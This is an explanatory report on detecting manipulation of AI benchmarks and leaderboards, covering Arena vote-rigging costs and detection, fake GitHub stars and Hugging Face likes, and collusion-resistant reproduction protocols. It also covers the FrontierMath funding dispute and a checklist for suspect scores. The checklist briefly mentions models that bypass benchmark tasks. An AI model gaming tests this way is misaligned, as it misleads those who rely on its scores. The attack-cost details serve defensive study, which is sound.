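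Rate limits lower m, the number of battles allowed per account, and a login tied to a phone number or an email address raises the price of each account. If the site allows 100 battles per account, an attacker needs 450 accounts for 45,000 battles. The site can also reject repeated prompts, which forces the attacker to prepare a new one for each battle. At the estimated $2.20 per prompt, 45,000 battles would cost $99,000. Rejecting repeated prompts works less well against developers who promote their own models, because they can hide a watermark in the answers and recognise it whatever the prompt.

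A statistical test can look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. It multiplies the probabilities that honest users would have made each of a user's choices. If L is the product, the test statistic is

T = −2 ln L.

The site simulates many honest users and flags an account if at most 1% of them have a test statistic T at least as high as the account's. Suppose honest users prefer a certain model in 40% of its battles, and one account votes for it ten times out of ten. An honest user would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this, so the test flags the account.

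The test has several weaknesses:

- It flags 1% of honest users by design, or about 1,000 people out of 100,000.
- An attacker can spread the votes over many accounts. Under equal sampling of 129 models, an account has to start about 645 battles to meet the target ten times.
- It is less useful if the target is already popular, because votes for a favourite look normal.
- An attacker can follow the public ranking whenever the target isn't in the battle. In the simulations, this was enough to avoid detection.

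A leaderboard can add random noise to its published scores, so that an attacker who copies the public ranking also copies its errors. This improved detection, but it makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

Min and colleagues got similar results. With their most effective attack, an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes normally could cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank. Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote against a model with at least a 70% chance of winning, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. That filter also discards honest votes. If the favourite should win 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes go against it, and discarding them makes it appear to win every time.

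The Arena's current defences are hard to determine. In early 2025 it had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and it was adding a login. LMArena's 2024 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which described some of these measures, is now marked as out of date. Arena's policy of April 2026 requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a score, but it doesn't mention screening for bots or suspicious voters. In its FAQ, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like.

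The Arena may have stronger defences than it describes, since publishing the details could help attackers. Its ranking code is public, and according to its policy, anyone can use the code and the released data to audit the leaderboard. But the Arena releases only part of its data. The FAQ mentions prompts, results and model pairings, but not who cast each vote. Without that information, outsiders can't look for groups of accounts that vote together.

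### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Sellers offer stars online, usually in batches of 50 or 100, for as little as $0.10 each. To measure the problem, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a tool called StarScout and searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

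- **Low activity.** The account has given only one star and done at most one other thing, in the same project on the same day. StarScout found 1.06 million such stars.
- **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts have starred at least ten of the same projects together. Each project must have stars from at least 25 of those accounts within a 30-day period. This pattern accounted for 4.93 million stars.

A project can receive fake stars without buying any, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. StarScout therefore counts a project as having a fake-star campaign only if it received more than 50 suspected stars in one month, these were more than half of that month's stars, and suspected stars make up over 10% of its total. These criteria left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. StarScout could miss a project that bought exactly 50 stars, the smallest common batch.

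StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. Its false-positive rate is harder to measure because nobody can tell for certain whether a particular star is fake. He and colleagues instead checked how many projects had since disappeared from GitHub, and found that 90% of those with suspected campaigns had, compared with 5% of a random sample. This suggests that most of the flagged projects had something wrong with them, but GitHub could have removed them for malware or piracy instead of fake stars. The low-activity pattern is weak evidence by itself. Only 14% of the projects StarScout flagged using this pattern alone had disappeared, compared with 79% when it also applied the burst rule.

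Most of the deleted projects had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues think they were mainly malware. They also classified about 580 projects that were still online. AI projects made up 17%, the largest category after spam and malware, and many were code for academic papers or products from start-ups.

Fake stars don't seem to attract many real users. He et al. found that a 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. Careless project owners might both buy stars and fail to attract users, so this doesn't establish cause and effect.

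In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) tested whether faked popularity leads developers to use a package more. They chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked acquaintances to star them, then bought another 50 stars for 25 of these. The typical package gained 20 stars, or 69 if it also got bought ones, but downloads didn't measurably increase over the following months. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the typical download count from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect. Larger campaigns might work better. Both experiments measured use by developers, so they can't show whether fake stars mislead investors or employers.

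### How to find accounts that act together

A lockstep search treats the data as a grid of accounts and projects and looks for a block with few empty cells. In this invented example, each cell shows the day an account starred a project.

| Account | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 41 | 90 | |
| B | 5 | 43 | | 20 |
| C | 4 | | 92 | |
| D | | 44 | 91 | 70 |
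| E | 60 | | | 12 |
| F | | 10 | 30 | |

Suppose the search looks for four accounts and three projects, with stars from at least three of the accounts on each project within a week. Accounts A to D and projects 1 to 3 meet this rule. Nine of the 12 cells in that block are filled, and the dates in each column are close together. Accounts E and F starred some of the same projects but at other times, so they aren't part of the group. The search allows empty cells because a seller may not use every account for every customer.

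If three people star a project on random days in a year, the chance that all three do so within the same week is about 1 in 900. The chance that this happens on three projects is less than one in 700 million. But a search of GitHub covers more than 60 million accounts, which form so many possible groups that even such rare coincidences will turn up. People also don't choose days at random, because many read the same news. StarScout requires 50 accounts and ten projects, which makes coincidences much less likely.

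Checking every possible group would take too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook used to find fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one project, then repeatedly adjusts the time window and looks for the largest group of accounts and projects that fits the rule. This is fast, but it can miss groups.

### Likes and downloads on Hugging Face

The clearest Hugging Face case came in May 2026, when an account copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model, and added a program that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy became the site's top trending project, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours.

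Of the 667 accounts that liked the project, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. It would be remarkable if 98.5% of a project's real fans had names in one of these two formats, though real people do choose such names and HiddenLayer doesn't say how common they are among ordinary users. Some of the accounts also followed a second publisher, whose six projects contained nearly the same malicious program. HiddenLayer thinks the downloads were almost certainly inflated as well, but it doesn't have similar evidence about who downloaded the project.

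Download counts can be distorted in many innocent ways. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) warns that automated systems can raise them by fetching the same model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model each time it tests its software could add thousands of downloads without meaning to promote it. In the forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reports that some models' all-time totals dropped from one day to the next, and asks whether Hugging Face had corrected them afterwards. The cause is unknown. Investigators should therefore save their own daily copies of the counts.

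Having many downloads but few likes isn't suspicious by itself. Across 66,909 models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. Comparing a model with others of the same type and age is more useful.

### When real enthusiasm looks like a campaign

A popular launch produces the same burst as a paid campaign. For example, curiosity about the announced scores could easily explain why Reflection 70B topped Hugging Face's trending list so quickly. News coverage also brings in people who open an account, star one project and never return, which matches StarScout's low-activity pattern. Readers of a newsletter that recommends ten projects could produce the lockstep pattern if enough of them star each one.

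StarScout's burst rule is more likely to wrongly flag small projects than large ones. Suppose a launch brings a project 3,000 stars in a month, 150 of them from people who do nothing else on GitHub. StarScout doesn't flag the project, because those 150 are only 5% of the month's stars. But if a teacher asks 60 students to open accounts and star the course's code, and the project gets 20 other stars that month, the project meets every condition for a suspected campaign.

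An investigator should therefore compare a burst with bursts from similar launches, not with the project's own quieter weeks, and check whether it followed a news story or a popular post. Account ages can also help. All the stars that Shen and colleagues bought on 12 May 2023 came from accounts created around 20 April. A news story also attracts new accounts, but most of them would be created after the story, and many older accounts would join in.

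Sellers can avoid these checks by using older accounts and delivering the stars slowly. About 15% of the accounts in StarScout's suspected campaigns also uploaded code and created projects. He and colleagues checked some of these accounts by hand and couldn't always tell whether they were real. GitHub has more data to check, such as whether many accounts share an IP address.

He and colleagues say that StarScout's results alone don't justify removing a project or an account. Even if 99% of the flagged projects had bought stars, about 186 of the 18,617 would be innocent. They therefore named only projects that were obviously malicious.

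## Designing independent reproduction that resists coordinated manipulation

Fake accounts do the most damage when a community relies on strangers' reports to decide whether a score is real. If a developer claims 80% on GPQA Diamond and invites people to check, a coordinated group could flood the discussion with false reports that the score was or wasn't reproduced. It could also win over trusted testers with money, jobs or early access to models.

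### Why counting reports fails

A false report takes a few minutes to write, while an honest one requires a real run, which can cost thousands of dollars on a large agent benchmark.

Suppose 100 people answer an open call for results, and 20 of them are colluding. If everyone posts once, honest reports outnumber false ones by 80 to 20. If each colluder opens ten accounts, 200 of the 280 reports (71%) are false. Filters for coordinated accounts make this harder but don't prevent it. If a filter removes three quarters of the false reports, the colluders can open 40 accounts each and get the same result. They can also get around weighting by reputation if they are patient enough to build up reputations, or if they buy old accounts.

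The alternative is to decide how many results will count, and whose, before anyone reports. Extra accounts are then useless, and an attacker has to get real people selected as one of the limited number of reproducers.

### A protocol for testing one claim

1. The organiser publishes a plan that names the model, the evaluation setup, the number of testers and the gap between scores that will count as a disagreement. Hashes of the files go with it.
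2. A public lottery picks the testers from a vetted pool.
3. All testers use the same setup.
4. The questions come from a held-out set.
5. Each tester publishes a hash of the results before anyone reveals theirs.
6. The testers then reveal their scores and per-item records.
7. Someone else re-runs a random sample of those records.
8. The organiser combines the scores with a statistic that a minority can't move far, such as the median.
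9. A permanent log keeps every result, including disagreements and withdrawals.

None of the existing schemes described below combines all nine steps.

The plan prevents the organiser from changing the rules after seeing the results, for example by accepting a larger gap. The hashes should cover the questions as well as the program that selects them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran a public test using the original evaluators' recipe and got different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. The plan can also include a hash of the weights for an open model, but for a closed model it can only name a version and a date, unless the developer offers attestation.

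### Drawing the testers by lot

Vetting checks that each member of the pool is a real person with only one place. It can also test competence by having candidates reproduce a score the organiser already knows. Limiting the pool to one person per organisation prevents a single employer from filling it.

Some colluders will still pass. If a share q of a large pool is colluding, the probability that they hold a majority on a random panel of seven is

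Σ C(7, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(7−j), for j from 4 to 7,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from seven. For q = 20% this is 3.3%. The table shows other cases.

| Colluding share of the pool | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% |

Larger panels help a great deal when colluders are rare but much less when colluders make up 40% of the pool, so vetting testers may be a better use of money than adding more of them.

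These figures assume a fair draw. If 20% of the pool is colluding, an organiser who can secretly repeat the draw would need about 30 attempts, on average, to get a colluding majority. To prevent this, the organiser can publish a numbered list of the pool and a rule for picking from it, then apply the rule to a future public random number, such as the result of a national lottery.

Refusals can also skew the draw. If colluders always accept an invitation and honest testers accept only half the time, a pool with 20% colluders behaves like one with 33%, and the chance of a colluding majority rises from 3.3% to 17%. Paying testers and asking them to commit to serving when they join the pool would reduce this problem. The log should also list everyone who declined.

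### Fixing the setup

The testers can't compare their scores if they use different prompts, time limits or numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, for example, publishes the exact prompt, a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and a rule that forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. The number of attempts matters just as much. Another Epoch AI analysis found that GPT-5 solved 46% of the FrontierMath problems at least once in 32 runs, which is a different measurement from the average score of one run.

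Testers who share a setup also share its mistakes, so seven honest testers who use a faulty grader will agree on the wrong score. The organiser could therefore ask one more tester to write new evaluation code from the written description and report that result separately. A large gap between that result and the others would suggest a problem in the code or the description. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another.

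### Keeping the questions secret from developers and testers

New questions prevent a developer from preparing for the test, but any tester who sees them could pass them on. If 20% of the tester pool are colluders, 79% of random seven-person panels will include at least one. The developer should therefore commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights before any tester receives the questions. This works well for open models. With a closed model, the questions go to the developer's own servers, so testers should use each question only once and finish quickly.

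*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. The method uses the same kind of protected hardware as attestation, but both sides upload secret material, and nothing runs until both have approved the code. The hardware then returns overall scores and shuts down.

Code is difficult to approve when it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A neural network consists mostly of ordinary mathematical operations, so its owner can hide the design while the tester confirms that the hidden code has no way to copy the questions.

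Researchers used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only five questions and an old model, GPT-2. The protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. But Google owned the tested model and ran the cloud, so the testers depended more on the chip manufacturer than they would have with a separate cloud provider. Many of the researchers also work at Google. An independent group should therefore repeat the test on another company's machines.

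### Committing before comparing

A tester who sees other testers' results first may copy them, out of laziness or fear of looking incompetent. A commit-then-reveal procedure prevents this. Each tester publishes a hash of their result by a deadline and reveals the result only after all the hashes are public. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes to check that nobody changed their result.

A hash of the score alone would expose the score. A single run of GPQA Diamond has only 199 possible results, so anyone could calculate all 199 hashes and see which one matches. Testers therefore add a salt, a long random string that they keep secret until they reveal the score.

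In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) built a system in which an AI judge commits to a mark for an anonymous answer on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) before the program reveals which model wrote the answer. In their pilot with 58 questions, some judges gave different marks when told which model had written the answer. However, only three of the 36 comparisons in the two main results tables have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The case for committing first doesn't depend on this result. But the blockchain record only proves when the judge fixed the mark, so outsiders have to trust whoever runs the judge not to have told it beforehand which model wrote the answer.

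Colluders can agree on a false score before they commit, but they can't adjust it afterward to look plausible beside the honest results. They may also refuse to reveal a result that turns out to be inconvenient, so the log should show every hash that a tester never opened.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype platform, PeerBench, in which contributors commit to secret tests and at least three randomly chosen reviewers rate each test. But reviewers can see one another's ratings, and their reputations depend on how closely they match the consensus. Reviewers who systematically deviate can also lose a deposit. These incentives would penalize an honest reviewer who disagrees with a colluding majority. According to the table above, colluders who make up 20% of the pool would have a majority on a panel of three about 10% of the time. It would help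 to hide the ratings until every reviewer has committed to one, and to judge reviewers by later re-runs instead of by agreement.

### Re-running a random sample

Per-item records make checking less work, because someone else can repeat a sample of the items instead of the whole test. The organiser must draw the sample after the tester has committed to the records, or the tester could produce genuine records for only the sampled items.

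Suppose 5% of a tester's records are false and a re-run always exposes a false one. The probability that a random sample of 60 includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 1% of records are false, the same sample has a 45% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95% requires 299 records. If 5% are false but a re-run exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of detecting one with the original sample falls to 78%.

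Detecting falsified records by re-running them is much harder when model outputs are random, because some honest records will also fail to match. Batzner and colleagues compared public records for three models with their own new runs on 14 tests. On one, WikiFact, about 92% of the individual marks agreed, which they consider consistent with random sampling of answers. At that rate, 60 honest records would produce about five mismatches, so a single mismatch is not evidence of falsification. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, an auditor would have to find at least nine mismatches before flagging the records. If 5% of the records were falsified, the expected number of mismatches would be only 7.6, and the chance of detecting the falsification would be 34%, compared with 95% if outputs were deterministic. Re-running 300 records would raise the 34% to about 80%.

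It also helps to repeat the questions on which the rerun and the stored record disagree. If the record shows a correct answer to a question that the model solves half the time, ten new attempts will all fail only about one time in 1,000. If the model solves the question one time in ten, all ten will fail 35% of the time, so the original answer may have been a lucky guess. The direction of the mismatches also matters. Random variation produces about as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, whereas a tester who inflates a score only marks wrong answers as right.

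*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of the submissions to a shared collection, covering each organisation at least once per cycle. The chance of catching a false submission depends more on the number of re-runs than on the percentage. With 500 submissions, there would be ten re-runs. If these were a simple random sample and 5% of the submissions were false, the chance of catching at least one would be 40%.

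Under that proposal, a result also gets a flag if the re-run falls outside the interval reported with the original score. The strictness of this check depends on what the interval covers. If it covers only the variation between runs, an equally noisy re-run of an honest score will fall outside a 95% interval about 17% of the time. If it also covers the choice of questions, false alarms become rare, but the check misses small inflations. With this wider interval, the check would catch a four-point inflation only about 15% of the time for a model that scores about 70% on GPQA Diamond with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs.

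### Combining the results

Suppose four honest testers get 68.2%, 69.7%, 70.2% and 71.2% on GPQA Diamond, and three colluders report 94.9%. The mean of the seven scores is 80.6%, which no tester reported, while the median is 71.2%, the highest honest result. As long as colluders are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. Colluders can still push it to the edge of that range, which would add about 1.6 points on average in this example if runs vary by 1.6 points.

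The organiser should publish all seven scores beside the median, because a gap this large between two groups needs an explanation. The minority could be dishonest, or could be the only ones who noticed an error in the instructions. If four of the seven colluded, they would control the median, and only the per-item records and the re-runs could expose them.

Random variation in the model's outputs also affects the comparison with the developer's claim. If the developer ran the test once on the same questions and runs vary by 1.6 points, an honest claim should fall within about 3.5 points of the panel's median 95% of the time. A developer who adds three points to a real result would pass this check about 60% of the time. The margin would be narrower if the developer and each tester ran the test several times.

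### FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a developer

FrontierMath's difficulties came mostly from ownership and access, which no panel of testers could have fixed afterwards. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's mathematics problems, owns them, and has their statements and solutions. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. For another set of 50, OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

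Epoch AI couldn't disclose OpenAI's role when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, because OpenAI didn't give permission until shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, quoted by The Decoder, later wrote that "we should have pushed harder" for openness. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

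OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath when the best previous models managed about 2%. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model do much more computation per problem. OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but wrote in January 2025 that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

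In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive, because a scientist caught lying loses a career, while a technology company may gain by misleading people just long enough to win a market. Romer also objected that the 50 extra problems weren't really held out, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them just as Epoch AI could. And because other developers had no access to the problems, the arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage whether or not it trained on them.

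Romer was wrong to predict that Epoch AI wouldn't be allowed to test o3 independently. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its results on 18 April. The released model solved about 10%. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched this, and the public o3 was a different version, tuned for chat and with less computing power. The 25% could therefore be a real score from a model and setup that outsiders never got to test. The 10% score is also hard to reconcile with the worst suspicion, that OpenAI trained the released o3 thoroughly on the solutions it held, because the model should then have done much better.

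Romer's objection to the held-out problems is sound. Withholding only the answers keeps a developer from copying them, but a developer that has the problem statements can still hire people to solve the problems or collect practice material on the same topics. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. Epoch AI's April test still showed how well the released model performed under a standard setup, which was the most useful thing for the public to know. It couldn't check the December claim, because that would have required access to the December model and its settings.

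### Who counts as independent

A developer can inflate a reproduced score without fake accounts if it chooses which testers publish. Suppose it invites seven honest people to run GPQA Diamond and lets only the one with the highest score publish. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points, the published score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. The log should therefore list every invitation, and the developer should have no veto over publication.

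*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It recommends public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they examine. One option would be a common fund that pays auditors the same fee whatever they find.

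Dependence on early access is subtler than dependence on money. A tester who needs new models before release has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that supplies them, even without a contract. Offering access on the same terms to everyone in the pool would weaken that incentive. Epoch AI has moved in this direction with a newer collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page on the collection, it offers the programs that check solutions to anyone who pays, and commits to treating buyers uniformly and giving nobody exclusive access. No single developer controls the benchmark, although developers still help fund it.

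Employees of rival companies are not independent either. They may be excellent testers, but the pool's register should show the connection, and the lottery could exclude them from panels that test models from their employer's competitors.

### What community result-sharing schemes verify

In February 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face began collecting scores from model pages into benchmark leaderboards. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation says that anyone can propose a score for any model. Only the benchmark, the task and the score are required, while the source of the result and notes on the setup are optional. According to InfoQ (2026), the site records who added or changed each result and when.

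That history is useful for tracing manipulation, but the scheme does little to stop it. Nobody vets the people who submit scores. According to a newer version of Hugging Face's documentation, a model's author can remove a disputed community score by closing the proposal. This lets developers remove invented failures from their pages, but also real ones. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard. A neutral reviewer, or a rule that disputed scores stay visible with a label, would be safer.

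The word "verified" can also mislead, because neither Hugging Face nor Evaluation Cards, a related site, uses it to certify an independent reproduction. On Hugging Face, it means that the evaluation ran on the site's own computing service with a particular testing program. This is good evidence that a run took place, but the developer may have started it. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* guide says the mark goes to results submitted through an organisation's official account. This protects against impersonation but doesn't show whether the organisation's numbers are right. Readers may well meet both meanings, since another Evaluation Cards guide describes how a single result can appear on both sites.

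Every Eval Ever, the archive that Batzner and colleagues describe, handles disagreement better. It had results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. It records whether the developer or an independent party ran each test, and it keeps conflicting results side by side, including the two LLaMA scores. Contributors can't alter an accepted record, only add a correction or a retraction. The archive's main weakness is missing information, which often makes disagreements impossible to explain. 98% of rows don't identify the service or machine that ran the model, and only 23% give the sampling temperature, averaged across the archive's 31 source formats.

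In one case, per-item records explained why a reproduced score differed from the official one. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran a reasoning test on Pythia, the model's answers earned a few points, but the official record had a score of zero. All the official answers were empty, which pointed to a fault in the service that had run the model. A table of overall scores would have shown only that Pythia did badly.

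### Multi-laboratory replication in other sciences

Psychologists have organised replications across many laboratories for more than a decade. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers used one shared protocol to repeat 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants. Ten of the effects held up consistently. Chemists have long used proficiency tests, in which a coordinator sends portions of the same material to many laboratories to measure. The coordinator often combines the reported values using a median or a similar average, so that a few bad measurements don't distort the result.

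Both resemble the protocol above, but neither has to deal with anonymous crowds. The participants are established laboratories with addresses and reputations, so one person can't easily pose as 50 of them. Laboratories usually volunteer for such projects, which works when nobody is trying to take the project over, but a benchmark with commercial stakes is better off choosing participants by lottery.

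When more laboratories join a psychology replication, each recruits new people, so the combined result generalises better to people as a whole. But if seven testers all run a benchmark on the same 198 questions, they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and the organiser has to give them different questions to reduce it.

### Secret questions and public checking

Keeping questions secret helps prevent models from training on them, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, about 19 months after announcing the benchmark, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. A panel of testers using the uncorrected version would have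 agreed with one another and reproduced the same incorrect scores.

Publishing the problems wouldn't necessarily have revealed the errors much sooner, since the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified were public for about a year and a half before OpenAI reported them. But a small public sample can help, because twelve problems drawn at random from the original set would have included about five with errors. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that people who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score comes from deeper mathematics or from problems that were easier than expected.

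The simplest compromise is to keep questions secret until use and publish them afterwards. First Proof does this to test AI on research mathematics. In its third round, five AI systems worked on ten problems in early October (First Proof, 2026). Thirty experts then met to grade the anonymised solutions, and on 14 October the organisers published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and logs. Outsiders can check everything except how the next round's problems will compare with these. But the organisers need new problems every time, and ten are too few to separate systems of similar ability. In this round, the best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven.

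PeerBench applies the same idea in stages. Contributors publish a hash of each test when they submit it, reviewers see small random portions as images they can't copy, and the full test becomes public when it retires. If the owner instead makes a separate salted hash for each question, anyone can check the revealed questions without learning anything about the rest. However, PeerBench sends its questions to developers' own interfaces, and Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the questions its first model received to train the next one. They discuss testing all models at the same time on questions used only once, which is fairer but makes developers wait and uses up good questions quickly.

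A benchmark doesn't need to be secret if nobody knows the answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 math problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list and a budget of $300 per problem in advance, and reported every result, including failures. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Anyone can run the proof checker, so fake accounts can't change whether a proof is valid. But few benchmarks have answers that a program can check this way, and a solved problem can't be reused.

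Per-item records need a similar compromise. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers need individual responses to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to, and presents an archive of ten million responses to 155,000 questions. For a held-out set, the organiser could publish the marks for each item immediately and release the text once the questions are retired.

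### Costs and small developers

Seven full runs cost little for a short multiple-choice test but can cost a lot for agent tests. The budget for FrontierMath Erdős is up to $20,400 per model, so a panel of seven could spend $142,800. Human grading adds to the cost. GPT-6 Astra's ten First Proof solutions cost $36 to produce, but grading the round took 30 experts two days. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing just the runs already in their archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the more expensive agent tests.

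If only large companies can afford a reproduction, a small developer's honest claim will look less trustworthy than a large company's inflated one. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest submission fees, with public money to support academic participants. They also suggest deposits that participants lose for misconduct, but these are harder on people with little money, and a wealthy attacker may accept the loss as a business expense.

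Sampling is a cheaper way to include small developers. On a 500-item benchmark, seven testers who each re-run 60 of the developer's published records need 420 attempts in total, fewer than a single full run. This checks the developer's records but does not produce seven new scores. An organiser could also choose which claims to test by lot and pay for the tests from a common fund, so that an honest small developer pays nothing extra. If one claim in ten gets a full panel, a developer who publishes ten false claims has a 65% chance of facing at least one panel.

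## Weighing several warning signs without accusing the innocent

A benchmark claim can show several warning signs, such as an odd error bar, a lower score on reworded questions and a failed reproduction. Each can have an innocent cause, so someone has to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Medical reviewers have a published procedure for making a similar judgment about suspect drug trials.

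### How medical reviewers reach a judgement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several systematic reviews (studies that combine all the trials of a treatment) concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reviews included trials that appear to be partly or wholly invented. One trial's spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. Without those trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit.

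The finished tool appears in a paper by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*. They started the final selection with 69 possible checks, surveyed more than 130 experts in each of two rounds, and kept 21 checks in four domains:

- notices after publication (3 checks), such as a retraction;
- conduct, governance and transparency (5), such as late or missing registration of the trial;
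- text and figures (2), such as duplicated passages or images;
- results (11), such as impossible means for whole-number data, the problem GRIM detects.

Two reviewers answer the checks independently, then confer. They grade each domain, then the whole trial, as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". Failing a certain number of checks does not automatically determine a grade. A retraction is usually enough for serious concerns, and reviewers can stop there. The overall grade should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain grade. Reviewers should ask the trial's authors about uncertainties and record the reasons for each grade.

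The reviewers exclude trials that raise serious concerns. If a trial raises only some concerns, they calculate the combined result with and without it.

Forty people tested a draft of INSPECT-SR. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and the middle half of the times ran from 27 to 74 minutes. Thirty-seven of them thought their judgements were reasonable, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the judgements were right. There is no definitive test for invented trials to compare the judgements with, and journals leave many bad trials unretracted. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore don't present INSPECT-SR as a test for fraud, and they write that concerns about a trial "do not constitute an accusation of research misconduct".

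Some reviewers use a cut-off instead. In *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, two investigators scored trials on another checklist, TRACT, and set a threshold of 8, which they call arbitrary. A cut-off makes decisions easier to repeat, but whether a trial counts can then depend on a trivial fault.

### A checklist for benchmark claims

The table below adapts the four domains to benchmark claims. The adaptation is new and untested. A "yes" to a decisive question is enough to show that readers can't rely on the score as published, but it doesn't show who is to blame. A "yes" to a suggestive question needs support from other evidence.

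| Domain | Question | Weight | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | Has the developer withdrawn or corrected the score? | Decisive | A correction to some other score |
| Notices | Has a leaderboard removed the team's earlier results? | Suggestive | An honest mistake in the earlier entry |
| Disclosure | Did the developer test a different model from the one it released? | Decisive | A difference the developer stated openly |
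| Disclosure | Are the number of runs or other parts of the setup missing? | Suggestive | Careless reporting |
| Text and tables | Do the developer's own documents give different scores? | Suggestive | Different dates, setups or benchmark versions |
| Results | Is the score impossible under a setup the developer has confirmed? | Decisive | A typing error, which still needs correcting |
| Results | Do the stored marks give a different score? | Decisive | Records from another run |
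| Results | Did the model bypass tasks, according to transcripts that a person has checked? | Decisive for those tasks | Rules that allowed it |
| Results | Did the developer train the model on the test questions, according to its own data? | Decisive if the score is meant to measure performance on unseen questions | Filtering before training |
| Results | Do scores vary too little or too much? | Suggestive | Error bars that measure something else |
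| Results | Does the model do worse on new or reworded questions? | Suggestive | Harder questions |
| Results | Could luck in choosing among variants explain the lead? | Suggestive | A developer that tested only one variant |
| Results | Do independent testers get a lower score? | Suggestive, but strong if several testers used the same model and setup | A different version, service or grader |

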